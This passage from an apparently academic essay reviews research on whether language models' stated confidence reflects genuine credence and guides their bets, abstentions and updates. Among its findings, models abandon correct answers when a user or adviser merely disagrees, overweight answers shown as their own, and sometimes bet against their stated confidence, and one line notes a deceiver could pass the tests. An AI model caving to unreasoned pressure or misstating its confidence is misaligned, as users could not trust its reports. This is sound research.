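Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, offer a different explanation of why the reports are unreliable. They trained one set of probes to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe's predictions of accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual results. Stated confidence was also easy to predict, but from a different direction in the model's activity. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

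Steering the models along the confidence direction changed the confidence they stated. On one set of questions, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence from 48.5% to as high as 88.3%, or lowered it to 18.9%. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer the model on each question. On mathematics problems, this reduced a Mistral model's calibration error from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points. They conclude that the model has the information it needs but fails to use it in its reports. However, the probe was trained on records of which answers were right, so it supplied a connection between the model's activations and correctness that the model itself may never have learned.

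The two studies asked about confidence at different times, so this result need not conflict with the evidence from Gemma. Miao and Ungar asked the models how likely they were to solve a problem and told them not to solve it, whereas Kumaran and colleagues asked about an answer that was already in the text. *CALIBER* (2026) treats these as two different quantities. Before answering, a model can estimate only its chance of getting the question right. Afterwards, it can estimate the chance that a specific answer, such as "Venice", is right. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence was usually somewhat better after the answer, especially in mathematics, though probes on the models' internal activity still did better than stated confidence.

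Miao and Ungar also describe a "reasoning contamination effect". With a prompt for a confidence rating alone, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. With a prompt for both a rating and a solution, they pointed in opposing directions, with a similarity as low as −0.63. But the second prompt called for the rating before the solution, and the researchers measured the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal might therefore come from the instruction to do two tasks, and it does not show that working through a problem corrupts a model's confidence.

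### When nearly every answer gets 95%

Small models' stated confidence can carry almost no information about whether their answers are right. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models 524 trivia questions and had them state their confidence as a percentage. On average, the models stated 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers, but they got only 59% to 76% right. The AUROC of their stated confidence ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, and it was above chance only because of the few answers with lower figures. Cacioli used one simple request and always took the model's most probable output, so another prompt might have produced more varied figures. The ten verbal classes that worked for Gemma 3 27B did not help, because most of the small models stopped answering the trivia questions properly when the prompt included them.

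A companion study examined the internal activity of one such model, Gemma 3 4B. The model gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.55. Yet probes on that activity scored between 0.62 and 0.84 on the same questions. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) then tried to train the model to report more of this information. He sampled ten answers to each training question and used the number of correct answers as the target for the model's stated confidence. The planned version failed because it excluded questions that the model usually got wrong, which left hardly any examples of low confidence. After he restored those questions, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence rose to 0.77. Training with the same targets shuffled among the questions had no such effect.

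The retrained model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%, so it had learned to sort its answers into two groups but not to express degrees of confidence. Its accuracy on trivia had also fallen by 7.5 percentage points. The experiment was exploratory, since Cacioli had not planned the successful version in advance. Still, it suggests that stating 95% on nearly everything can be a habit of expression that training can change. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes something similar in Qwen3 4B, which seems to speak assertively unless internal features associated with uncertainty override this default.

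### Automatic evaluation and reasoned judgement

The swap experiment is evidence against the sceptic's view that the 85% depends only on the type of question. The swap changed the rating without changing the question or the answer, and activity at the same position also predicted which answers the model would reject. This partly matches what a dispositionalist looks for. But the evaluation appears only after the model has answered, so it is not itself a standing belief about Venice, even if the model draws on stored knowledge to produce it.

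The timing also suggests that the 85% is not entirely a fresh verdict. In these experiments, the model seems to have formed much of its judgement of "Venice" when it gave that answer, before the user asked for a number. The prompt forbade reasoning, so the model had little opportunity to reconsider. A person who had to state her confidence immediately would probably rely on her first impression too, even if she could give a more considered figure with more time. This leaves open whether reporting such an impression counts as introspection.

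An automatic evaluation need not be associative, since both bare inferential transitions and Sosa's estimates of one's own risk of error can be unconscious. For example, a model might compare two latitudes within its layers and store the result at the newline before anyone asks how sure it is.

An evaluation doesn't have to rest on reasons either. The lutefisk diner's revulsion is also an automatic evaluation, and it does not respond to reasons. Similarly, "Venice" might seem to fit the question only because similar words have often appeared together, in which case the activity at the newline would reflect familiarity. The experiments on Gemma located the evaluation and altered it directly, but they did not vary the evidence for an answer. If swapping the two latitudes in a prompt also reversed which city was rated higher at the newline, familiarity would be a much less plausible explanation.

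## Whether stated confidence predicts what the model does

If the evaluation that Gemma forms after it answers affected only the confidence rating it gives when asked, it would matter little to a dispositionalist. Ramsey tied degrees of belief to readiness to act, so a stated confidence of 85% should also affect which bets a model accepts, which answers it checks and which answers it stands by. Early tests found large mismatches between what models said and what they did. More recent work with stronger models has found that stated confidence matches their decisions much more closely, although it matches those decisions better than it matches whether their answers are correct.

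### Reported mismatches

In an early test, *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) asked 12 open models multiple-choice questions about probability, such as how likely a fair die is to land on a particular face. Models that correctly chose 1/6 did not give the six faces equal probability when they had to continue a story in which someone had thrown a fair die and the text broke off just before the result. They strongly favoured 1. The later version of the study, *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2026), reports that irrelevant earlier events in the text also shifted these predictions.

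Mondal and colleagues called the predictions the model's "revealed belief", but any belief they reveal may be about how the text will continue. A novelist who knows that dice are fair might still have her characters throw a six more often than one time in six. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model's stated 1/6 was insincere, though it is a good reason not to use a model as a random number generator.

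Bets are a better test because the model can gain by using its own estimate. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. Each model stated its confidence that an event would happen, then saw the market's probability and could bet up to $100. It was told to maximise either its expected winnings or the expected logarithm of its wealth.

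Suppose a model has $100 to bet and estimates an event's probability at 85%, while the market price implies 70%. A ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens costs 70 cents and has an expected value of 85 cents by the model's estimate. To maximize expected winnings, the model should bet the full $100. With logarithmic utility, which penalizes heavy losses much more, it should bet (0.85 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) of its money, or $50.

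The models often bet against the side favoured by their own stated confidence. None chose the favoured side more than 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and its smaller version chose it less than half the time. When the instruction was to maximise the logarithm, most models' bets were further from the best bet than betting nothing would have been. But each model mostly chose the same sides under both instructions, so the choices were not random.

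The models might have revised their estimates after seeing the market's figure, which could explain timid bets. But a model that moved from 85% towards the market's 70% would still have no reason to bet against the event. Confusion about odds could explain more. If a model gives an event 60% and the market gives it 70%, the right bet is against the event, even though the model's own estimate is that it will probably happen. The prompt stressed that the models should bet in line with their beliefs, which could easily be read as an instruction to back the more likely outcome. Pal and colleagues tested whether the models could handle odds using a fair coin, and six of the seven always chose the right side. But neither side of a fair coin is more likely, so this test could not have detected the confusion.

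Two other experiments found weaker mismatches. In one, models answered trivia questions and, if unsure, could use a search tool that was guaranteed to be reliable. Pal and colleagues tested only whether models searched more often when they were less confident, without assuming a confidence level at which they should search. A score of 1 meant perfect agreement and 0 meant none. Most models scored above zero but well below 1, and one Mistral model's stated confidence had almost no relation to its searches. In the other, a user told the model its answer was wrong. Models were somewhat more likely to keep answers they had been more confident in, as measured by token probabilities or repeated sampling.

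Calibration did little to predict which models acted consistently. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the experiments, although seven models are too few to establish much. To explain the mismatches, Pal and colleagues suggest that the usual measures may miss the confidence a model acts on, or that there may be no fixed internal confidence to measure. They think both explanations may be partly right.

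### What a stated probability leaves out

Any test that compares a model's stated confidence with the best decision must assume something about the model's preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or decline to decide. They tested two things that should hold for any roughly rational agent whose credence is the probability it states, whatever its preferences.

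The stated probability should be sufficient, meaning that an observer who knows it should learn nothing more from the model's decision about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states 30% for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have the condition, so its calibration is perfect. Suppose it also diagnoses the condition in 20 of these patients, 10 of whom have it, and not in the other 80, 20 of whom have it. The patients it diagnoses are twice as likely to be ill as the others, so its decisions use information that the stated 30% leaves out.

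As the stated probability of illness rises, the model's decisions should also move in one direction, towards the options that are more valuable if the patient is ill. This is less demanding than requiring a fixed threshold, because a model can be inconsistent in borderline cases and still pass.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. All 16 pairings of model and task failed the test of sufficiency, but the failures were often small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of about 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and 15% for Llama. Decisions clearly moved in the right direction in 9 of the 16 pairings, and clearly in the wrong direction only for Llama on fever.

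Passing both tests would not prove that a model believed what it said. As Yamin and colleagues point out, it would show only that the model's choices looked like those of some roughly rational agent with that credence, and a skilled deceiver could pass too. Failing does not prove much about the model's credences either. In the 100-patient example, the model might have had a credence of 0.5 for 20 patients and 0.25 for the rest, acted on those credences, and reported both as "30%". Good credences would then have guided its decisions, but it would have reported them too crudely.

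The same models' stated probabilities were often incoherent. For example, the probability that a patient has heart disease should equal the average of the probabilities for each age group, weighted by how likely the patient is to be in that group. The models violated this rule by much more than a simple statistical program did, and the models whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities were not always the most coherent. So a model can act on its stated probabilities even when they are incoherent.

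### One hidden variable behind 16 answers

If a single report is a noisy expression of a model's credence, the natural remedy is to ask many questions and infer the credence from all the answers. Smolin and Wilder did this with nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, using 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the models read a patient's profile and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and considered whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

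Each case came with 16 prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, and two asked the model to choose among five verbal or numerical ranges. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these let the model set its own standard for deciding, while the other 12 specified the stakes in three ways, at four levels each.

For a given level r, the three ways are equivalent for anyone who cares only about the expected result. Suppose a bet wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. If the credence is p, the expected gain is rp − (1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds 1/(r + 1). If missing a case is instead described as r times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss is rp without screening and 1 − p with it, so screening is better above the same threshold. The third version gives this threshold, t = 1/(r + 1), directly. The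 table shows the case r = 2, where the threshold is one third.

| Version | Credence of 0.30 | Credence of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen if the probability is at least 33.3% | below the threshold: do not screen | above the threshold: screen |
| A missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm | 0.60 for not screening, 0.70 for screening: do not screen | 0.80 for not screening, 0.60 for screening: screen |
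| Win 2 points if the patient is ill, lose 1 if not | expected loss of 0.10: decline | expected gain of 0.20: accept |

The other levels were 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case with one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1. They assumed that a higher z always makes the model more likely to act, but let each prompt have its own threshold and sharpness. To get the odds that the model acts, they divided the odds corresponding to z by the odds corresponding to the threshold, then raised the result to a power b, which measures sharpness. For instance, if the threshold is one third and b is 4, the model acts 76% of the time when z is 0.40 and 35% of the time when z is 0.30. With a very large b, it would almost always act at 0.40 and almost never at 0.30.

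They estimated these settings from some of the cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the model's statements about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They mainly measured concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values and is again 0.5 at chance. For the most capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and z explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

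Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowing more flexible relations between z and the answers, made almost no difference to the predictions. For the strongest models, the method also worked on a new domain with a new way of describing the stakes, neither of which Smolin and Wilder had used to estimate the settings. We would not expect a variable that only summarised the models' habits with one kind of prompt to carry over so well.

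For the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other available answers combined. If those answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, for example, where chance is 0.5, the stated probability would have to reach more than 0.86. A user of these models can therefore get most of the information from one question instead of asking 16 every time. The stated probabilities of weak models were much poorer summaries of their other answers.

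The wording of a decision also mattered less for more capable models. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to act on the equivalent threshold, while GPT-5.6 Terra switched close to the instructed threshold in all three versions. The weaker models may have disliked risk, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, but credences inferred from their bets alone would have been too low.

These results make it unlikely that stated probabilities are unrelated to what models do. They are compatible with Pal and colleagues' experiments, which used older models and a market that required comparing two probabilities. The results also suggest why every model failed the test of sufficiency. When Smolin and Wilder used the inferred z instead of a single report, capable models' decisions added very little information about the true outcome. Much of what a stated probability leaves out may therefore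 be noise in how the model expresses its credence.

The strongest model's decisions change at about 10% when the bet pays 9 to 1 and at about 33% when it pays 2 to 1, so it has to be treating z as a probability. A sceptic could still doubt that z is a belief, because the 16 prompts for a patient all contain the same profile and z might measure how ill the patient sounds. That would explain why the answers rise and fall together, but it would explain the two thresholds only if the model treats how ill the patient sounds as a probability. A sceptic who accepts this could still refuse to call z a credence, but would expect the model to make the same decisions.

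### How much depends on the reasoning already written

An inferred credence might belong to the trained weights, or only to an instance that has begun to reason about the case. To distinguish these possibilities, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain. They sampled five pieces of reasoning per case, without requiring the model to commit to a number, and then asked for a probability five times after each piece. This gave 750 answers per model and domain.

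The piece of reasoning that came before an answer typically explained about half the variance in a model's answers to the same case. If the reasoning did not matter, answers that followed the same piece would be no more alike than answers that followed different ones.

The reasoning affected decisions as well. Smolin and Wilder gave the model all 16 prompts after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. An instance's own stated probabilities predicted its decisions better than the probabilities stated by an instance that had reasoned differently about the same case, though the latter still usually did better than chance. Instances of the same model therefore share something like a common starting opinion, which each instance's reasoning then changes in a different way.

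This makes a stated 85% harder to interpret. If one instance happens to think about the winters in Vladivostok and another recalls the latitude of Venice, they might give 60% and 85%, and each might bet accordingly. A dispositionalist could say that each instance has a different credence. Someone who thinks that models judge would say that each reached a verdict as it reasoned. But an associationist can reply that the same words preceded both the report and the decision, and may have cued both. The experiment varied the reasoning at random and did not test whether better reasons moved the model further than worse ones.

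### Standing by an answer

A model can also decide whether to stand by an answer it has just given. Kumaran had four models answer multiple-choice questions without a reasoning trace, then asked them in a separate prompt how likely each answer was to be right. Later, each model saw the question and its answer again, and chose either to give the answer to a fictitious user or to abstain, in which case the user would be told "I don't know".

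On Frankish's account, an opinion can serve as a premise in reasoning. The model could not use its confidence rating this way because the later prompt did not include it. Any agreement between the rating and the decision had to come from something that influenced both.

For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated how well it separated answers the model stood by from answers it withheld, and how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. The decision-truth gap is the difference:

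gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

A gap of zero means that confidence predicts the model's decision and the correctness of its answer equally well. Across eight pairings of a model with one of two question sets, the median gap was +0.13 for confidence stated on a scale of ten labelled classes, +0.20 for confidence stated on a scale from 0 to 100, and +0.018 for token probabilities. So stated confidence predicted what the model would do with its answer considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was true, while token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

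The result was similar for four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 pairings, with a median of +0.16. In these experiments, however, the model had its earlier reasoning trace in context both when it rated its confidence and when it decided whether to abstain. Hedges in the trace could have both lowered the rating and made the model more likely to abstain.

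### Why the gap alone proves little

A positive gap could arise even if stated confidence reflected only the model's honest estimate of the chance that its answer is right. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 60% to another 50, of which 30 are right. The model is perfectly calibrated. If it withholds every answer below 75%, its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly (an AUROC of 1). But its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.70, because 20 of the answers at 60% and 5 of those at 90% are wrong. The gap is +0.30, more than twice the median that Kumaran found on the labelled scale.

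Kumaran recognised this and compared two accounts. In the first, stated confidence is a noisy estimate of the truth, and the model abstains when it falls below a threshold. In the second, stated confidence also includes a readiness to commit that is unrelated to whether the answer is right. To decide between them, he examined the part of stated confidence that was not predicted by token probabilities, his proxy for the model's evidence about the truth. For example, if an answer's token probability predicts a rating of 70% and the model gives 85%, the unpredicted part is 15 points.

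Kumaran argued that if the first account were correct, the part of stated confidence left after removing token probabilities would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor abstention. This remainder did predict abstention in all eight pairings, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance, and in several pairings answers with a lower remainder were slightly more likely to be right. When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from token probabilities, what was left predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

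This is good evidence that stated confidence adds little information about the truth beyond what token probabilities provide. It does not clearly refute the first account, because the noise would predict abstention if it affected both the rating and the decision. Suppose two answers are each 75% likely to be right, but the model mistakenly takes one to be 90% likely and the other 60%. If it makes the same mistake when it decides whether to abstain, it will give the first answer and withhold the second. The error, like the remainder, will then predict the model's decisions but be unrelated to correctness.

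The model in this example acts on a mistaken estimate of its own chances of being right, not on a separate urge to commit. The remainder's slight tendency to point away from the truth fits this explanation less well, but the median was too close to chance to be strong evidence against it. Kumaran allows that a poor estimate of correctness can still be a form of confidence. What he calls readiness to commit may therefore be partly a stable misjudgement of which answers are right.

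His experiments inside Gemma 4 31B show that information about whether the model will abstain is present before it has seen any mention of abstaining. A probe on the model's activity just after its answer predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.94, while a similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Before the model had answered, the abstention probe reached 0.68, so most of this information appeared once there was an answer to evaluate. The signal was also close to binary, with the answers falling into two clusters. The smaller cluster contained 15.7% of the answers, almost the same as the 15.3% that the model later withheld.

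Kumaran also tested whether stated confidence and abstention share a cause. He built a steering direction for stated confidence, then removed the part it shared with the direction for token probabilities. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it already abstained so rarely. Steering along the part specific to token probabilities also affected abstention. Whether a model answers or abstains therefore seems to depend both on the probability it assigns to the answer and on a further evaluation that its stated confidence partly expresses.

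### Whether confidence causes abstention

In an earlier study, published in March 2026, Kumaran and colleagues asked whether confidence causes models to abstain or merely accompanies abstention. In the first round, GPT-4o had to choose one of four options and was right 63.7% of the time. In the second, it could also abstain. It did so on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. Its confidence in the first round, measured by rescaled token probability, was the best predictor of abstention in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily relevant information could be retrieved. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when this confidence was about 77%, although nobody had given it a threshold.

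The strongest causal evidence came from steering Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, as one would expect if it was attempting questions it would otherwise have avoided.

Kumaran and colleagues estimated that 67.1% of this effect of steering came from a shift in confidence from abstaining to the four answers, and 26.2% from a change in the rule the model used to turn confidence into a decision. The first figure is less informative than it looks, because abstaining was the fifth option and the model gave whichever option had the highest probability. Shifting probability from abstaining to the other options is therefore almost the same as abstaining less often. The steering direction may have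 captured a general willingness to answer as well as confidence in particular answers, because the researchers built it by comparing questions on which the best answer was far ahead of abstaining with questions on which it was only just ahead.

The researchers obtained stated confidence in a separate prompt. In all four models, it helped predict abstention even after controlling for token probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran later examined this combination in detail.

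Models can state useful levels of confidence but fail to act on them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers and found that models kept answering even when the penalty was high. They would have done much better by following a simple rule for when to abstain, based on their own stated confidence.

Models find an explicit threshold easier to follow. When Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain below a certain level of confidence, both the threshold and the model's own confidence strongly affected whether it abstained. But Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. A model may therefore fail to abstain because it has difficulty working out or applying a threshold, so the failure is weak evidence that it lacks the confidence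 it reports.

### Predicting conduct without predicting the truth

Confidence can predict what someone will do even when it is a poor guide to the facts, because people act on what they believe whether or not it is true. If Ramsey's traveller is wrongly convinced that he is on the right road, he will not stop to ask the way. His confidence predicts this behaviour very well, but it would mislead anyone who relied on it to find the town.

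Smolin and Wilder's main results also rest on a measure, concordance, that compares a model's answers only with its other answers. A model that was very bad at recognising kidney disease could score perfectly if it screened the patients it thought were ill. A high score shows that the model's reports and decisions reflect the same opinion. Testing whether that opinion is any good means measuring calibration and discrimination, which requires the patients' actual diagnoses.

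A user who hears that a model is 85% sure of Venice has therefore learned more about whether the model will back down than about which city is further north. This is close to what a dispositionalist would hope to find. The argument that a report expresses a credence depended on the premise that models have enough of the relevant profile. There is now good evidence that the most capable models have a substantial part of that profile in the three domains Smolin and Wilder studied. These models give a figure, bet on it, apply it to different stakes and act on it in much the same way when the wording changes. For weaker models the premise is doubtful, and for some of them it is probably false.

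The evidence covers single decisions about yes-or-no questions, so it does not show that a model would keep acting on its stated 85% through a long task with many steps. It also does not show that the model held this credence before it was asked. Smolin and Wilder's prompts told the models to reason before each answer, so a strong model could have estimated the probability afresh each time, reached a similar figure and compared it with the threshold. Its stable disposition would then be a tendency to reach the same conclusion repeatedly, which is compatible with the view that each report is a judgement.

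How these models handle different stakes gives that view some support. A model that takes a 9-to-1 bet but refuses a 2-to-1 bet on the same patient seems to infer its decision from a probability and a payoff. Learned associations would have to be elaborate to imitate this across many payoffs and domains. But the betting pattern is evidence only about how the model gets from the probability to the decision. The probability itself might still come from associating "hypertension" and "aged 70" with "kidney disease".

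## Whether stated confidence answers to evidence and reasons

A model that had judged the matter should revise its figure when it learned something relevant about the two cities, whereas a model that took "85%" from the general look of the question would keep saying 85%. But a revision alone is weak evidence of judgement, because a model might also lower its figure whenever a user sounds doubtful. If the figure reflects reasons, it should move in the right direction and by about the right amount when the model learns something relevant, and stay where it is when the conversation adds only repetition, pressure or irrelevant detail.

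### One update worked through

Bayes' theorem gives the right amount. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.85 that Venice lies further north than Vladivostok, and another model, which gets 70% of such questions right, answers "Vladivostok". If Venice is in fact further north, the adviser had a 30% chance of giving that answer. If Vladivostok is, the chance was 70%. The credence in Venice should therefore become

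(0.85 × 0.30) ÷ (0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70) = 0.255 ÷ 0.360 ≈ 0.71.

If the adviser had said "Venice", the same calculation would have raised the credence to 0.93. An adviser who is right half the time provides no information, so the credence should stay at 0.85. When there are two options, contrary advice should change the model's answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's credence in its original answer. So the 70% adviser should make this model less sure of Venice without making it switch.

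### True, conflicting and irrelevant evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with accompanying passages and asked for an answer and a confidence figure. Some passages supported the right answer, some had the supporting facts replaced with false ones, and some belonged to a different question. These were the results on science questions.

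| Passage | GPT-3.5: confidence | GPT-3.5: accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 67% | 93% | 73% |
| True | 94% | 84% | 99% | 92% |
| Conflicting | 83% | 57% | 88% | 68% |
| Irrelevant | 71% | 53% | 86% | 70% |

True evidence raised the models' stated confidence on every set of questions. Better evidence raised it more. Stated confidence was higher after a passage from a reputable source than after one from an anonymous post, and higher after a controlled experiment than after a casual observation.

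Irrelevant passages usually lowered confidence, though they should have had no effect. On the science questions, GPT-3.5's confidence and accuracy both fell by 14 points. The passages evidently interfered with its answers, and a model that can detect such interference should be less confident. GPT-4o's drop is harder to justify, because its confidence fell by twice as much as its accuracy.

The results for conflicting evidence are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues expected it to lower confidence, but it did so inconsistently. On mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's confidence rose from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. However, they averaged the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. If a false passage leads a model to switch its answer from Venice to Vladivostok, high confidence in Vladivostok is a reasonable response to misleading evidence. An experimenter would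 have to measure the model's confidence in Venice both before and after the passage to find out whether the passage lowered it.

### Clinging to an answer and giving it up too easily

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025; later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, avoided this problem by tracking confidence in the model's original answer throughout. The model answered questions about latitude, such as whether the town of Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8° or 25.3°. It then read a fictitious adviser's answer, along with the adviser's accuracy, and answered again. The researchers measured confidence by rescaled token probability, so the results concern the model's readiness to give an answer, not the confidence it would state.

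Gemma 3 12B, the main model tested, adjusted its confidence in the right direction, lowering it after contrary advice and raising it after agreement. It also changed its answer more often when the adviser was more accurate. But on average, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' theorem allows, while supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far. In the Venice example, overreacting that much to contrary advice would lower the model's confidence from 0.85 to 0.48 instead of 0.71, and it would switch away from a correct answer.

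The excess is clear from how confident Gemma had to be to keep its earlier answer despite contrary advice when it could not see that answer.

| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence below which Gemma should switch | Confidence below which it usually did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma seems to be sensitive to being contradicted. In the top row, where the adviser performs at chance, Gemma still usually gave up answers it was 70% sure of. The standard may be too simple, because it treats the adviser as equally reliable on every question. The prompt said that both models had trained on the same data, which might suggest that they find the same questions easy. Disagreement about an easy question would then be stronger evidence of a mistake than the adviser's average accuracy implies. But this does little to explain the top row, and it would also justify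 a stronger reaction to agreement, whereas Gemma's reaction to agreement was already nearly ideal by the original standard.

Showing Gemma its own earlier answer had the opposite effect. It changed its answer in 13% of trials when the earlier one was visible and 33% when the researchers had replaced it with "xx". Without advice, its confidence matched the ideal almost perfectly when the answer was hidden, and was 21 points too high when it was visible. When the task was to say which of two numbers was even, Gemma usually corrected a wrong answer that the prompt showed as its own, so it was not simply copying.

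The extra confidence disappeared when the prompt attributed the same answer to a different model. The opposite pattern would make more sense, because another model's answer is new evidence, whereas Gemma's own answer came from the same weights and the same question and contained nothing it could not work out again. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that, in other models with the same bias, presenting the model's answer as the user's made its confidence considerably better calibrated without any retraining.

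GPT-4o also stuck to its earlier answers when it could see them and overreacted to contradiction. All these models are now old, so the errors may be larger or smaller in current ones. But the two biases show that a conversation can change a model's stated confidence for bad reasons as well as good ones. The model might lower its 85% confidence in "Venice" sharply if a user objects without giving a reason, and raise it if the user merely asks it to look again at its answer.

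### Whether the probabilities fit together

Bayes' theorem is a rule for updating one set of probabilities to another, so applying it to a model presupposes that the model's probabilities are already consistent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore treats coherence as a precondition for reading a model's outputs as the result of Bayesian updating. It distinguishes coherence among answers to related questions in one chat from coherence across separate chats. Coherence across chats is harder to achieve because the model cannot adjust its later answers to fit its earlier ones.

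In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) summarise their 2025 research as suggesting that models cannot report credences that satisfy the basic axioms of probability, which require, for instance, that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. This generalisation is now out of date. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) found that seven recent models passed such simple checks almost everywhere, and so gave them a harder one.

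Suppose a model is given a record of a travel writer's checked claims, along with the writer's claim that Venice is further north than another city. In separate conversations, it gives a probability of 0.6 that the writer is careful, 0.9 that the claim is true if the writer is careful, and 0.5 that it is true if the writer is careless. By the law of total probability, its probability for the claim should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If it gives 0.85 when asked directly, it has in effect given two conflicting probabilities for the same claim.

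On problems like this, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated answers by less than two percentage points on average. Other models did worse, especially when several linked claims all had to be true. On the hardest problems of that kind, which described the evidence only in words, Claude Haiku 5.5's average discrepancy was equivalent to nearly 20 percentage points for a probability near 50%.

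Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate unstable answers from inconsistent opinions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average discrepancy. GLM's discrepancies mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the inconsistency. Gemini's varied about as much, but around values other than zero, so averaging would leave part of it. Within every model, larger discrepancies went with larger errors about the true probability. This is partly unavoidable, since two figures that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth, but it lets a user detect unreliable figures without knowing the answer.

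In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured a model's incoherence by the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against its forecasts. The models forecast events drawn from stock-return data. The guaranteed profit was larger when the events had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. This is a more serious failure than imperfect arithmetic, because details with no bearing on the question changed how consistent the forecasts were with one another.

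Departing from Bayes' theorem is not always a mistake, however. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* measures the gap between a model's actual update and the one Bayes' theorem requires given the model's own probabilities. Updates with a large gap often led to better performance on practical tasks than exact ones did. The study concludes that the models' probabilities describe the world inaccurately. Suppose the adviser who said "Vladivostok" is right 95% of the time, but the model estimates 70%. An exact update would take the model's credence in Venice to 0.71, when the adviser's true accuracy would justify 0.23. A cruder rule that took it to 0.48 would come closer. Such a model may be responding to good evidence that its explicit probabilities leave out.

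People fail these tests too. They often judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts (the conjunction fallacy). They also show the bias towards their own earlier answers. In an experiment that Kumaran and colleagues describe, people who had just made a yes-or-no choice about the direction of some moving dots shifted their later estimates of the exact direction to fit that choice. Incoherent probabilities are therefore not enough to conclude that models lack credences or never judge, because the same reasoning would apply to almost everyone.

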